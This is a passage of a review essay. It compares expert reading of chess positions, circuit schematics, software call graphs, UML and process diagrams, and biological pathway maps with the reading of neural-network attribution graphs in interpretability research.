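Gobet and Simon's 1996 review showed that experts keep a little of their advantage when the material is random, although textbooks had reported for years that they lose all of it. In 12 of 13 chess experiments, the strongest group remembered more of the random positions than the weakest. If skill made no difference, a result this lopsided would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The exception was the 1973 study, which had only one player at each level.

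The advantage is small on random positions. Players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale of chess strength correctly placed about one more piece, compared with about five more on real positions. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because masters wrongly placed no more pieces than weaker players in the experiments with data on these errors.

A more likely explanation is that someone who knows thousands of patterns will occasionally recognise one that appears by chance on a random board. In computer simulations, recall of random positions also improved as the program learned more patterns from real games. As the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* points out, knowledge of whole openings can't explain the difference, because a random board has no opening to recognise. An experienced reader of neural circuit graphs might likewise recognise a few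 small patterns in a graph that makes no sense as a whole.

### Technicians and circuit drawings

Egan and Schwartz applied the chess method to electronics in *Chunking in Recall of Symbolic Drawings* (1979). Skilled technicians and novices studied a circuit drawing briefly and then reproduced its symbols from memory. The technicians recalled more of the real circuits, but had no clear advantage when the symbols were scrambled. They also tended to recall symbols in functional groups, such as the parts of an amplifier, with shorter pauses within a group than between groups.

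Egan and Schwartz suggested that technicians may first recognise the type of circuit and then work out which symbols it should contain. For example, someone who recognises a power supply would expect a component that smooths the voltage. Recall would then partly test what technicians know about circuits in general. Function is also hard to separate from position, because designers usually draw the parts of an amplifier next to each other.

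The 1996 chess review gives two reasons for caution about such studies. Exposure times varied widely between fields, so the sizes of the technicians' and chess masters' advantages aren't directly comparable. Most of the experiments also had few participants, so they could easily have missed a small advantage on scrambled material. There is little other research to settle the matter. *Spatial cognitive processes involved in electronic circuit interpretation and translation* notes that very few studies have looked at how people read electronic diagrams, compared with the number on maps or network diagrams.

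### Spacing and grouping

Schematics also contain information that the formal notation doesn't define. The notation specifies only the components and their connections, so moving a resistor across the page doesn't change the circuit as long as its wires still join the same points. But engineers usually draw signals running from left to right, put the positive supply at the top, and keep parts that work together close to each other. Researchers call these layout cues secondary notation.

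Marian Petre and Thomas Green studied how electronics designers and programmers use these cues, and argued in *Learning to Read Graphics* (1993) that people have to learn to see what a diagram shows. Experts used spacing and grouping to find the relevant part of a schematic, and they changed their reading strategy to suit the question. Novices often had no clear strategy and could not tell meaningful spacing from accidental spacing, so they might see two unrelated components as connected because they happened to be close together.

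Experience doesn't make every diagram easy to read. In an earlier experiment by Green, Petre and Rachel Bellamy, even experienced users of a visual programming language took longer to answer questions about its programs than about equivalent programs in text. Petre (1995) concluded in *Why looking isn't always seeing* that whether a notation is visual or textual matters less than how well it supports the conventions experts expect.

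Chattratichart and Kuljis (2001), in *Some Evidence for Graphical Readership, Paradigm Preference, and the Match-Mismatch Conjecture*, also found some evidence that reading diagrams is a skill, in experiments with first-year students who used graphical programs. Even ordinary pictures rely on conventions. *Correction*, a review of research on pictures and words, describes Bishop's account of working with children in a non-Western culture. They had trouble with perspective drawings and the left-to-right order of comic strips, so pictures helped them learn much less.

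Readers of neural circuit graphs need to know whether a person or an algorithm arranged the nodes. Researchers who place supernodes by hand can make the spacing meaningful, for example by putting the two routes of the Dallas graph side by side. In an automatic layout, two features may be close together only because they share a token and layer. An expert who trusted the spacing in both would sometimes see a functional group that doesn't exist.

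### Recalling a circuit and predicting what it does

Remembering a diagram is not the same as understanding the circuit. A simple example is the voltage divider, which has two resistors in a row between a supply and ground, with the output taken from the point between them. If the supply is *V* and the upper and lower resistors are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the output is

*V* × *R*₂ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂).

Someone who recognises a circuit as a voltage divider can work out its output almost at once. With a 10-volt supply and two 1,000-ohm resistors, the output is 5 volts. A beginner might redraw the same circuit perfectly without knowing what it does.

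But the familiar chunk can lead to a wrong prediction. The formula holds only if nothing else draws current from the output. If another 1,000-ohm resistor connects the output to ground, it and the lower resistor together act like a single 500-ohm resistor, so the output falls to 10 × 500/1,500, or about 3.3 volts. A technician who saw only the familiar pair would still predict 5 volts. This mistake would be easy to make if the extra resistor were on another part of the page.

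Vicente (1992), in *Memory recall in a process control system*, measured recall and diagnosis separately. Experts and novices watched a simulated system of heated, flowing water, then recalled its final state and judged whether anything was wrong. They saw it on two displays. One showed only physical readings, and the other also showed variables describing how well the system was doing its job. With the second display, people diagnosed the system more accurately and had better recall of the variables that mattered most for the diagnosis. Recall can therefore be a useful clue if researchers look at which items people remember, not just how many.

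One experiment provides more direct evidence that expertise in electronics goes beyond memory. People had to find and correct an error in a circuit, change what the circuit did, or fill in a missing part. Experts were far more accurate than novices on all these tasks and worked more systematically. To make a similar case for neural circuit graphs, researchers would have to test whether training improves predictions about interventions, since better recall alone could come from learning the labels.

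### Can training remove the limits?

Chess masters and electronics engineers learned to read diagrams that would have confused them at first, but they trained under favourable conditions. The same patterns kept recurring, symbols kept their meanings, groups of symbols corresponded to functions, and learners could find out when they were wrong. Neural circuit graphs meet these conditions only partly, so lack of practice may not be the only reason they are hard to read today.

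Some patterns do recur. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. When "Aunt" appears for the second time, the head attends to the word that followed the first "Aunt" and copies it. Researchers have found induction heads in many language models, but the "Aunt Sally" graph doesn't show this because it leaves out attention. The two-step route in the Dallas graph is more visible, and it also appears in another model and on similar prompts. Readers could probably learn to recognise it quickly in simplified diagrams.

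Symbols are much less stable in neural circuit graphs than in schematics. A resistor symbol means the same thing in every schematic, but a feature belongs to one transcoder trained on one model. Another model will have different features, and so may a second transcoder for the same model. Two features labelled "Texas" may therefore respond to different things. A label can also be wrong, as when Ameisen and colleagues misread one of their addition features.

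A pattern's location also changes. Chess players recall less of a position when it is mirrored, which suggests that they learn patterns on particular squares. In a detailed attribution graph, adding a few words at the start of the prompt moves the whole mechanism to other columns, so the reader has to recognise it by its labels and connections instead of its location.

Functional groups are harder to establish in neural circuit graphs than in electronics. An engineer designs an amplifier as a unit and can usually say what each part is for, but nobody designs the features of a language model, so researchers have to infer from the features' effects which ones work together. A supernode gives the reader a ready-made group, but the grouping applies to one prompt, and the same features may have different roles on another.

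Feedback is often easier to get for neural circuits than for electronic ones, because a researcher can suppress some features and run the model again, while an engineer may have to replace a part. This would let people practise on hundreds of predictions. When a prediction fails, however, it can be hard to tell whether the reader misread the graph or the graph misrepresents the model. Useful practice would therefore need graphs that researchers had already checked. It would also need predictions about effects several hops away, because predicting direct effects tests very little.

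Even with good feedback, learning takes time. A common estimate is that a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks, and Simon and Chase suggested in 1973 that reaching a high level takes about 10,000 hours, or ten years, of practice. The rules of chess stay the same during those years, but AI companies replace their models much sooner, so only knowledge that carries over to the next model would build up over a career.

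Reading a chessboard or a schematic also involves much less line-tracing than reading a dense neural circuit graph. A chessboard has no lines to follow, and players work out from the rules which pieces attack each other. A resistor has two terminals and a transistor three. If every component had three terminals and each wire joined two terminals, a schematic would have only 1.5 edges per node. Chips have more terminals, but a pruned neural circuit graph can have dozens of edges per node. An experienced reader might know which edges to check, but would still have to follow each one through dozens of crossings in a static drawing.

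## Call graphs and other diagrams of software

A large program has far more parts than most schematics, and programmers often have to change code that someone else wrote. Two kinds of diagram can help them see how the parts fit together. In a call graph, each node is a function (a named piece of code that does one job). An edge from A to B means that A can call, or run, B. A dependency diagram shows larger units, such as files or classes (groups of related functions and data), and has an edge wherever one unit uses another.

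Software is a useful comparison for neural circuits because the source code determines what a program does, and a tool can extract the full call graph from it automatically. An attribution graph is only approximate, but if programmers also struggle to read large call graphs, inaccuracy can't be the only reason large attribution graphs are hard to read.

Even so, a call graph can contain paths that the program never follows. Suppose that *notify* sends either an email or a text message, depending on an argument, and that *remindByText* always passes the argument for a text message. The call graph still contains the path *remindByText* → *notify* → *sendEmail*, because it includes each call the program can make, even if the program never makes those calls in that sequence.

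Programmers seldom read such graphs whole. LaToza and Myers (2010), in *Developers Ask Reachability Questions*, cite an earlier study in which developers made little use of detailed code maps hung on the walls near their offices. The developers needed a lot of detail, but only about their current task, so the maps showed too little about that task and too much about the rest of the code.

### Reachability questions

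Programmers usually have a narrower question, such as what else might break if they change one function. LaToza and Myers call many of these reachability questions, which concern only the paths a program can actually follow. A downstream question is about which code of a certain kind the program can reach from a given point, and an upstream question is about what can happen before the program gets there.

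In the first of three studies, 13 developers each spent three hours making two changes to jEdit, a text editor with about 55,000 lines of code they had not seen before. Half of the changes contained a bug. LaToza and Myers traced eight of these bugs, about half, to a reachability question that the developer answered wrongly or never thought to ask. One developer assumed a function was fast enough to call more often, but it triggered a very slow operation four calls further on.

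In all eight cases, the code that would have corrected the mistake was only one to five calls away. For upstream mistakes it was 1.75 calls away on average, but developers found it hard to tell which calls could happen. For downstream mistakes it was 3.5 calls away on average, and developers had no reason to look at it. Short paths, like those in a cross-layer attribution graph, therefore don't guarantee that a reader will get the answer right.

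The second study surveyed 460 developers at Microsoft. They reported asking questions of this general kind more than nine times a day, and 82% rated one or more of the 12 listed questions as at least somewhat hard to answer. More experienced developers did not find the questions significantly easier, and neither did those who had worked longer on the same code. This seems to conflict with the large advantage experts have in recalling chess positions and circuit drawings, but experienced developers may get harder problems.

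In the third study, LaToza and Myers watched 17 developers at work for about 90 minutes each and examined the ten longest stretches of debugging or investigation. Nine of the ten centred on a reachability question, and the table shows five of these.

| What the developer wanted to know | Minutes |
|---|---|
| How does this code change a data structure? | 83 |
| Where does this error message come from? | 66 |
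| Where does the code assume that certain tables already exist? | 53 |
| Which resources is the program acquiring to cause this deadlock? | 51 |
| Is there another reason why this status value could be non-zero? | 11 |

These were the longest activities, so their times are worst cases rather than typical ones. Some of the time also had other causes. The developer looking for the error message lost part of the 66 minutes to a wrongly configured project.

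Most of these questions differ from those that people ask about attribution graphs. A call graph shows what can run before or after something else, not what influenced a result. To find what influenced a value, programmers can use a slice, which contains all the code that could have affected it. But only one of the 17 important reachability questions that LaToza and Myers analysed was about where a value came from. Slices can also be huge. For one question about jEdit, a slice would have included code from hundreds of functions, but the developer needed only five statements.

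### Showing only the relevant paths

In 2011, LaToza and Myers, in *Visualizing Call Graphs*, presented Reacher, a tool that draws only the part of the call graph that bears on the programmer's question. It works in four steps:

1. The programmer selects a function and searches upstream or downstream from it.
2. The programmer types part of a name, and Reacher lists the matching code that it can reach in that direction.
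3. When the programmer picks a result, Reacher draws it together with the original function and shows the paths between them as a single dashed line.
4. Double-clicking the dashed line shows the functions along the way, and clicking an edge opens the code that makes the call.

LaToza and Myers illustrate this with a developer who spent 40 minutes working out how one function could run without another running first. There were 96 paths between the two, some 13 calls long. Reacher's first drawing for the same question has three nodes.

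In a test of Reacher, 12 students and staff at Carnegie Mellon University tried to answer six questions about jEdit, with 15 minutes for each. Everyone used Eclipse, a standard program for writing code, for three of the questions, and Eclipse with Reacher for the other three. They succeeded on 78% of the tasks with Reacher (28 of 36) and 14% without it (5 of 36). The average time was 7.2 minutes with Reacher and 11.1 minutes without it. The true difference is probably larger, because anyone who ran out of time was counted as having taken 15 minutes.

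Even the small graphs were sometimes hard to follow. In some of the eight failures with Reacher, people missed a path that zigzagged or lay under other edges, and in others they overlooked a symbol at the end of a path. Reacher draws each function only once, which makes edges cross. Repeating a function wherever something calls it would have avoided this, but in one example the drawing would have grown from 8 rows to 97. Merging the copies of a feature in an attribution graph involves the same trade-off between size and edge crossings.

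Unlike the simple causal diagrams of Kleinberg and Marsh, Reacher's drawings depend only on the reader's question, not on the correct answer. But LaToza and Myers wrote the tasks as reachability questions, which Reacher is designed to answer, so participants did not have to work out what to ask. The participants also had no experience with the code.

Other tools have had mixed results. LaToza and Myers mention an experiment, also on jEdit, in which three tools for exploring code gave no significant benefit. *Stacksplorer* (2011) describes a tool that shows the relevant part of the call graph next to the code. Programmers using it did significantly better on three of four maintenance tasks.

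The closest parallel to an attribution graph is the Whyline, which Ko and Myers describe in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*. The programmer picks a question about something the program produced, such as why a line is blue, and the tool helps trace it back to its causes. In one experiment, novices with a Whyline fixed a bug significantly faster than experts without one. A newer tool, ReachHover, also works backwards, showing where data came from as a tree in the same window as the code. According to *Breaking the Bento Box* (2023), its designers first studied which reachability questions 72 professional developers met in practice.

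Most of these experiments are more than ten years old. Programmers can now ask an AI assistant to search the code, so the times would probably be different today.

### Pictures of a single run

Reacher analyses code without running it, so it has to consider everything the program might do. An execution trace records only the calls the program made in one run, much as an attribution graph describes one prompt. The trace contains no impossible paths, but it can be very long.

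Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen (2011), in *A Controlled Experiment for Program Comprehension through Trace Visualization*, tested whether pictures of traces help people understand a program. They used Checkstyle, a program with 310 classes that checks whether code follows a set of style rules. Two short runs produced traces of 17,126 and 31,260 calls. Their tool, Extravis, shows a trace in two linked views. One places the parts of the program around a circle and bundles the lines between them, and the other shows the calls in the order they happened.

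The 34 participants were mostly doctoral and master's students, with six people from industry. Half had only Eclipse, and half had Eclipse and Extravis. The table gives the averages for six tasks.

| | Eclipse only | Eclipse and Extravis |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 77 minutes | 60 minutes (22% less) |
| Score out of 24 | 12.5 | 17.9 (43% more) |

Both differences were statistically significant. Cornelissen and colleagues left the last two of the eight tasks out of the analysis because some participants ran out of time. The group with only Eclipse did better on one of those two tasks. Including the average scores for both would reduce the gain in correctness from 43% to about 32%, which is still large.

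Most of the gain came from three of the six tasks. In one, participants had to find classes that many others use but that use few others. In the other two, they had to find the calls between particular classes, and on one of these the average score rose from 1.6 to 3.5 out of 4. When participants had to describe the main stages of a run, the groups scored almost the same (2.6 and 2.9). The pictures therefore seem to have helped much more with finding specific connections than with describing what the program does overall.

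In the omitted task that favoured Eclipse, participants had to find out how the program handles warnings, without being given a class to start from. Cornelissen and colleagues think the people using Extravis didn't know what to look for in the trace. A researcher who opens an attribution graph without a specific question may have the same problem.

The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the pictures, because the group with only Eclipse had no traces. A plain searchable list of the calls the program actually made may have been enough to help. The result may also depend on the program. In an experiment by Jochen Quante that Cornelissen and colleagues describe, a different kind of graph built from program runs helped significantly with one system but not with another.

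### Diagram size and the 50-element guideline

The Unified Modeling Language (UML) is a standard family of diagrams for designing software. In *On the Impact of Layout Quality to Understanding UML Diagrams* (Störrle, 2014), 78 people, mostly students, answered ten questions about each of several UML diagrams. The diagrams varied in size, and each came in two layouts. The good layout aligned and grouped similar elements, and the bad one had crossings, bends and overlapping parts.

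Average scores fell as diagrams grew (correlation −0.42). The correlation was stronger for bad layouts (−0.49) than for good ones (−0.40), which Störrle takes as evidence that layout matters more in large diagrams. But with only 18 diagrams of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance, and it was reversed among people with less expertise (−0.40 for bad layouts and −0.62 for good ones). For people with more expertise, size and score were almost unrelated overall (0.02).

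Störrle recommends about 20 to 60 elements per diagram, so that average readers can answer about half the questions correctly. His own trend line is more optimistic:

score = 7.21 − 0.0137 × number of elements.

It predicts 6.9 correct answers out of ten at 20 elements, 6.4 at 60, 5.3 at 140 and five at about 160. The recommended range comes from the distribution of scores. There is no sudden drop at 60 elements, so the range is a rough guide and not a limit on what people can read.

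Another well-known number comes from business-process models, which are flowcharts of work such as handling a complaint. *Seven Process Modeling Guidelines (7PMG)* (Mendling, Reijers and van der Aalst, 2009) recommends splitting any model with more than 50 elements. The number comes from research on mistakes made by the people who draw the models, so it isn't evidence of the size at which readers get lost.

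The mistakes were logical faults in the model itself. For example, a flowchart might send each complaint down one of two branches and later wait for both to finish. Only one will, so the process gets stuck. An earlier study used 2,000 models from industry to derive a formula that predicts the probability of such a fault from a model's size and structure. This probability tends to exceed 50% for models with more than about 50 elements. The limit therefore depends on how much risk someone accepts, and a company that tolerated faults in only 10% of its models would need a lower limit.

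The association also does not prove that splitting a model prevents faults. Large models may describe more complicated work, and someone who splits one still has to connect the pieces correctly.

Mendling and colleagues also draw on a study in which 73 students answered questions about process models. The students understood a model less well when the symbols that split and join branches had more lines attached, among other things. This supports another of the seven guidelines, to keep the number of routes at each element low, but it doesn't establish a limit of 50. According to Column 2's *Process model comprehension* (2009), a blog report on a conference talk, Reijers himself thought the limit should be lower, perhaps 20 to 30.

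The two recommendations are based on different counts. Störrle counts boxes, lines and labels separately, while Mendling and colleagues count only the boxes and connecting symbols. A circuit diagram with 20 labelled supernodes and 40 arrows has 80 elements by Störrle's method, above the recommended range, and 20 by Mendling's, far below the limit.

### Reflexion models

A programmer can also start from a small diagram and use the full graph to check it. Gail Murphy, David Notkin and Kevin Sullivan introduced this method in 1995 under the name of software reflexion models. It has five steps:

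1. The programmer draws the main parts of the system as boxes, with arrows for the connections they expect.
2. A tool extracts the actual calls or other dependencies from the code.
3. The programmer writes a map that assigns each function or file to a box, often with rules such as "everything in this folder belongs to Orders".
4. The tool uses the map to turn the calls into arrows between boxes and compares these with the drawing.
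5. The programmer looks at the code behind any mismatch, corrects the drawing or the map, and repeats the comparison.

Suppose that a programmer draws an online shop with four boxes and expects three arrows. The comparison might look like this:

| Connection | Expected | Calls in the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen → Orders | Yes | 14 | Agreement |
| Orders → Database | Yes | 9 | Agreement |
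| Screen → Database | No | 2 | Surprise |
| Orders → Email | Yes | 0 | Absence |

The programmer now has to examine two calls and one missing connection instead of all 25 calls. The surprise may be a shortcut someone added to the code, or it may mean that the map has a function in the wrong box. The absence may mean that orders don't trigger emails, or that they trigger them in a way the tool can't detect.

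In a later case study, a Microsoft engineer used the method to understand Excel, which had more than a million lines of code. This suggests the method can work on very large systems, but a case study can't show how the engineer would have done without it.

With this method, circuit researchers would also have to write down their expectations first. If someone drew the expected Dallas graph without the direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", the comparison would mark that edge as unexpected.

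In a dense attribution graph, though, almost every pair of boxes may be connected, so nearly everything would be a surprise. The researcher would have to decide in advance how strong a connection must be to count. As with supernodes, positive and negative edges between two boxes could also cancel out.

### Names and labels

Programmers rely heavily on names. In the Reacher experiment, people who had only Eclipse mostly used function names to decide which functions to open. This works fairly well because someone wrote each function for a purpose and chose a name to describe it. A name can still be misleading, or people can read too much into it. In the first study by LaToza and Myers, one bug arose because a developer wrongly assumed that a piece of code had nothing to do with scrolling. But a programmer who doubts a name can read the code to find out what the function does.

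Features have no intended purpose, and a person or another AI model labels them afterwards by looking at examples of text that activate a feature and guessing what they have in common. If a label is in doubt, researchers have no source code to consult and can only check it with more examples and interventions. So when a reflexion model of a neural circuit shows something unexpected, the researcher has to consider that either the drawing or a label could be wrong.

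Labels also affect the map from features to boxes. A programmer can often base the map on folders that existed before anyone drew the diagram, but a circuit researcher has to create the groups. The researcher may be tempted to put a feature in the "Texas" box because it has a strong edge to "say Austin". The comparison would then confirm the expected arrow whether or not the feature is related to Texas. To avoid this, the researcher could assign each feature to a box using only the text that activates the feature, before looking at any edges.

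## Pathway maps in biology

Cell biologists have to infer from experiments how the parts of a cell affect each other, whereas programmers can look up every call in the source code. The biologists collect their results in pathway maps, which are diagrams of molecules and the reactions between them. These maps are probably the closest precedent for neural circuit graphs, because they show causes and effects, often have hundreds of nodes, and describe mechanisms that nobody designed.

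### The map of a growth factor receptor

The epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR) is a protein in the outer membrane of many cells. It responds to epidermal growth factor (EGF), a protein that arrives from outside the cell, and can make the cell grow, divide or survive. Several cancer drugs act on it. The response begins like this:

1. EGF attaches to a receptor.
2. Two receptors with EGF attached form a pair.
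3. Each receptor adds phosphate groups to certain sites on the other. This change, called phosphorylation, is a common way for cells to switch proteins on or off.
4. The proteins Grb2 and Shc attach to the phosphorylated sites and bring a third protein, Sos, to the membrane.
5. Sos switches on a protein called Ras, which passes the signal on.

Although a paragraph could explain these five steps, biologists draw a map because the full system also has many branches, feedback loops and connections to other pathways, and because different laboratories discovered different parts of it. In *A comprehensive pathway map of epidermal growth factor receptor signaling* (2005), Oda and colleagues combined the findings of 242 papers into a map with 322 species and 211 reactions. A species is a molecule, or several molecules joined together, in a particular state, so the same protein with and without a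 phosphate group counts as two species.

The map is large but sparse. Each reaction has a small symbol with lines to whatever it uses, produces or depends on. If reactions had four lines on average, the map would have 533 nodes and 844 edges, or about 1.6 edges per node. The typical pruned image graph from Mazur and colleagues has fewer nodes but about 19 times as many edges.

In the 2020 experiment, most people failed to find shortest paths among 100 unlabelled nodes, even at two edges per node. Biologists reading the map have names to guide them, and they can also learn from its overall shape. Oda and colleagues describe this shape as a bow tie, in which many inputs lead to a few central molecules, which lead to many outputs.

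Other groups have mapped whole diseases. The COVID-19 Disease Map, which an international group of researchers began in 2020, contains dozens of diagrams with thousands of elements in total.

### One reaction in three notations

For a long time, biologists chose their own symbols for drawing pathways. One chart of how cells control their division used one symbol with eight meanings, and the literature contained nine symbols for a single meaning. Textbook arrows cause similar confusion. In 2005, a group of biochemists, modellers and computer scientists began work on a standard, the Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN), and published the first version in 2009.

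SBGN consists of three separate languages, because its developers thought that a single diagram of every possible interaction would be incomprehensible. SBGN Bricks, a collection of templates, shows how to draw common events in each of them. One example is a kinase (a protein that phosphorylates others) acting on a protein X:

- In process description, lines run from X and from ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate, to a small process symbol. Lines from this symbol lead to phosphorylated X and to ADP, which is what remains of the ATP. Another line connects the kinase to the process. The drawing has six nodes and five edges.
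- In entity relationship, the kinase and X each appear once. X has a marker for its phosphorylation site, and a line from the kinase shows that it promotes giving this marker the value "P".
- In activity flow, an arrow leads from the activity of the kinase to the activity of phosphorylated X. This drawing has two nodes and one edge.

| Language | What it shows well | What it omits or handles badly |
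|---|---|---|
| Process description | Chemical changes and their order | It needs a separate node for each state of a protein, and can't easily show that one state is more active than another |
| Entity relationship | Everything that influences a protein, in one place | It leaves out the order of events, and has trouble with molecules that appear, disappear or move |
| Activity flow | Which activities promote or inhibit others | It leaves out the chemistry, so one arrow could stand for many different mechanisms |

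How much detail a pathway map should show depends on what it is for. According to *Quick tips for creating effective and impactful biological pathways*, the same event can appear as "PI3K activates AKT" or as two chemical steps, in which PI3K turns one fatty molecule into another, which then attaches to AKT. The short version may be enough for a cancer researcher, but a biochemist will probably want both steps.

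Activity flow is the closest of the three to a simplified circuit diagram such as the one for Dallas. SBGN's developers advised against using an activity flow diagram alone and recommended linking it to more detailed diagrams where possible. The same advice would make sense for supernodes, since an arrow between two of them doesn't show which of their features it connects.

The SBGN standard defines what symbols mean but not where they go. It also gives no meaning to colour or line thickness, partly because photocopying or shrinking a diagram can destroy such differences. Two SBGN diagrams can therefore look very different but mean the same thing. A designer who wants to use line width to show the strength of an edge has to go beyond the standard.

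Some map makers also change the meaning of the symbols. *HIDmap*, a 2026 map of how the human immune system develops, uses an adapted form of activity flow. Its arrow for positive influence means that a cell carries a certain marker molecule, and its arrow for a change of state means that one cell type develops into another. These uses are sensible, but even a reader who knows SBGN has to check the legend.

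### How states multiply

Process description is the most widely used of the three languages, according to SBGN's website, but it is the least suited to proteins with many states. A protein with ten sites, each of which can be phosphorylated or not independently of the others, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. In each state, any of the ten sites can change, which makes 10,240 possible reactions. If two copies of the protein can form a pair, there are 524,800 different pairs.

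Nobody can read a drawing of all these states, but a short set of rules can describe them. The rule "A kinase can phosphorylate site 1, whatever the state of the other sites" covers 512 reactions. Each site needs one rule for adding a phosphate and one for removing it, so 20 rules replace all 10,240 reactions. An entity relationship diagram is compact for the same reason, and would show the protein once, with ten markers.

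Blinov, Faeder and colleagues (2006), in *A network model of early events in epidermal growth factor receptor signaling*, applied this method to the first steps of the EGFR response. They wrote 20 classes of reaction for EGF, its receptor, Grb2, Shc and Sos, and generated every species and reaction that these implied. The result was 356 species and 3,749 reactions. The species come from only two sites on each receptor, one for Grb2 and one for Shc:

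| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| States of the Grb2 site (bare, phosphorylated, with Grb2, with Grb2 and Sos) | 4 |
| States of the Shc site (bare, phosphorylated, with Shc, with phosphorylated Shc, with Grb2 added, with Sos added) | 6 |
| States of one receptor, ignoring EGF | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Single receptors, with or without EGF | 2 × 24 = 48 |
| Pairs of receptors with EGF | 24 × 25 / 2 = 300 |
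| Molecules and complexes not attached to a receptor | 8 |
| All species | 48 + 300 + 8 = 356 |

An earlier model of the same interactions had only 18 species. It assumed that all the sites on a pair of receptors change together, that a pair can't separate while it is phosphorylated or has another protein attached, and that only one other protein can attach to a pair at a time. Blinov and colleagues found that both models fitted the existing measurements equally well, but the larger one also made new predictions, for example that different sites become phosphorylated at different times. The small model may therefore be enough for understanding the general course of the response, but not for studying individual sites.

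Rules save space only if the sites are mostly independent. If the behaviour of each of the ten sites depended on the exact state of the other nine, each rule would have to specify one of 512 combinations, and there would again be 10,240 rules. Even with 20 rules, a person needs a simulation to predict how the amounts of all the species will change together.

An attribution graph avoids this growth by showing only the features active on one prompt. A diagram covering every prompt would still grow this way unless a few rules could describe how the features combine.

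### Dividing a network into levels

Reactome, an online database of pathways, makes its diagrams smaller by nesting them. A broad topic such as signal transduction contains families of receptors, one of these families contains the EGFR pathway, and that pathway contains individual reactions. In the EGFR diagram for the rat, the RAF/MAP kinase cascade, a chain of later reactions, appears as a single element with its own diagram.

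Reactome also draws groups of attached molecules as one node. One such node in the rat data consists of an EGF-like molecule, a receptor with six phosphorylated sites, and two other proteins. Those sites allow 64 combinations, but the node represents only one, so whoever built the diagram has already decided which state matters here.

Nesting works well when readers can answer most questions from one level. But a reader who wants to follow the signal through the RAF/MAP kinase cascade has to open another diagram and remember where the path left the first one. If something in the cascade also acts back on the receptor, neither diagram alone shows the full loop, and the reader has to piece it together from both.

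### Do more arrows bring more understanding?

Supporters of large maps value them mainly as shared stores of knowledge, which can be useful even if nobody reads the whole map. Every arrow in HIDmap has references attached, so a reader who doubts an arrow can check the papers behind it. Oda and colleagues published their map both as a picture and in a standard file format for biological models, so a program can search it, for example for everything downstream of a drug's target.

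A map alone usually can't predict how much of each molecule a cell will have or when. *The Logic of EGFR/ErbB Signaling* points out that simulating a set of reactions also requires their speeds and the starting amounts of the molecules, and that researchers usually have to estimate these. A logical model instead treats each molecule as on or off, so it needs far fewer numbers but can't represent small changes.

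The biologist Yuri Lazebnik doubted that collecting facts in diagrams was enough. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he imagined biologists trying to repair a transistor radio with about a hundred parts. They would sort the parts by appearance, remove them one at a time, and record what each was connected to and what happened without it. This would help if a part had burnt out, but would probably fail if several parts were badly tuned, because tuning doesn't show in their appearance or connections.

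Lazebnik called biology's typical arrow diagrams "usually useless for a quantitative analysis", even when they make overall sense. He argued that an engineer could fix a radio because a circuit schematic has standard symbols and gives the value of each part. SBGN diagrams have standard symbols but don't have to include quantities.

His essay is a thought experiment and partly a joke, so it isn't evidence about how well people read diagrams. But its tuning example applies well to neural circuits. Suppressing features one at a time is much like removing parts of the radio, and could miss behaviour that depends on the balance between several features.

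Another objection is that even a complete, quantitative map might not explain anything. People often feel they understand a process when they see that it resembles another one. For example, the cycle of cell division and the daily cycle of sleep and waking both behave like clocks that outside signals can adjust. A map of either system wouldn't show this, even with more arrows. Someone has to propose a simpler model that leaves out most of the details.

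Despite these objections, a large map can be a good store of facts without being a good explanation. It can also lead to a simple idea, as the EGFR map did with the bow tie, but a reader can use that idea without looking at the map's 211 reactions.

Neural circuit graphs have almost the opposite problem to SBGN diagrams. Every edge of an attribution graph has a numerical value, but researchers have no common set of symbols for drawing it. A standard could specify, for example, that a blunt bar always means a negative effect and a certain outline means a supernode. Readers could then move between diagrams from different laboratories without relearning the symbols. However, a standard would not make the typical pruned image graph less dense or its feature labels more accurate.

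### What studies of users have found

Most studies of people who use pathway displays have collected their requirements rather than measured how well they understand a map. In 2005, researchers interviewed life scientists, listed their requirements, and had biology experts assess five popular pathway programs. The most important requirements included building and updating pathways automatically from the literature and overlaying other information on them. Designers can use these findings to identify missing functions, but an expert's opinion of a program doesn't show whether people draw correct conclusions with it.

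Later work has also focused on users' tasks and needs. Researchers interviewed for *A taxonomy of visualization tasks for the analysis of biological pathway data* stressed that direction is important, including the difference between an edge that runs both ways and one that has no direction. The paper also notes that one edge in a pathway often has to join more than two things, as when a reaction turns two molecules into two others. Most graph-reading experiments used edges that join only two nodes, so their results may not apply exactly to pathway maps. In *A cognitive task analysis of a visual analytic workflow*, Mirel, Eichinger and colleagues (2011) examined the thinking involved in exploring networks of interacting molecules, and considered the tools for it to be at an early stage.

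There appears to be no controlled experiment on how well people understand a whole pathway map. Biologists have used such maps for decades, so they must find them useful for something, perhaps mostly for looking up one molecule and its neighbours. But this doesn't show that anyone can predict from a map of 322 species and 211 reactions what will happen when a drug blocks one of them. Researchers could test this by giving biologists either the full map or a short summary, asking them to predict the results of known experiments, and checking their answers.

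## Interactive exploration and static pictures

A biologist looking up one molecule and its neighbours needs only a small part of a pathway map on the screen. Interactive software can store a graph of almost any size and show whichever part the reader asks for. A graph's stored size is the number of nodes and edges in the data, and its visible size is the number on the screen at once.

Many experiments on "large" graphs report only the size of the whole graph. Of the studies that Yoghourdjian and colleagues surveyed, 24 used graphs with more than 500 nodes, and 20 of these tested tools for extracting parts of the graph. Most did not report how many nodes people could see. Answering a question about a 5,000-node graph by looking at 30 nodes at a time shows that people can find and read the right 30 nodes, but not that they can read all 5,000. Of the 80 studies without interaction, 70 used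 graphs with at most 100 nodes.

Marner and colleagues projected a graph with 7,885 nodes and 427,406 edges onto a wall-sized display, where people could see it all at once, but participants only had to untangle the drawing. Yoghourdjian and colleagues believe that finding a path in it would have been almost impossible.

### Highlighting a neighbourhood

Highlighting marks the relevant part of a graph while leaving the rest visible. Ware and Bobrow (2004), in *Motion to Support Rapid Interactive Queries on Node-link Diagrams*, tested a version in which the relevant part moves. People answered faster and made fewer errors with motion than with static highlighting.

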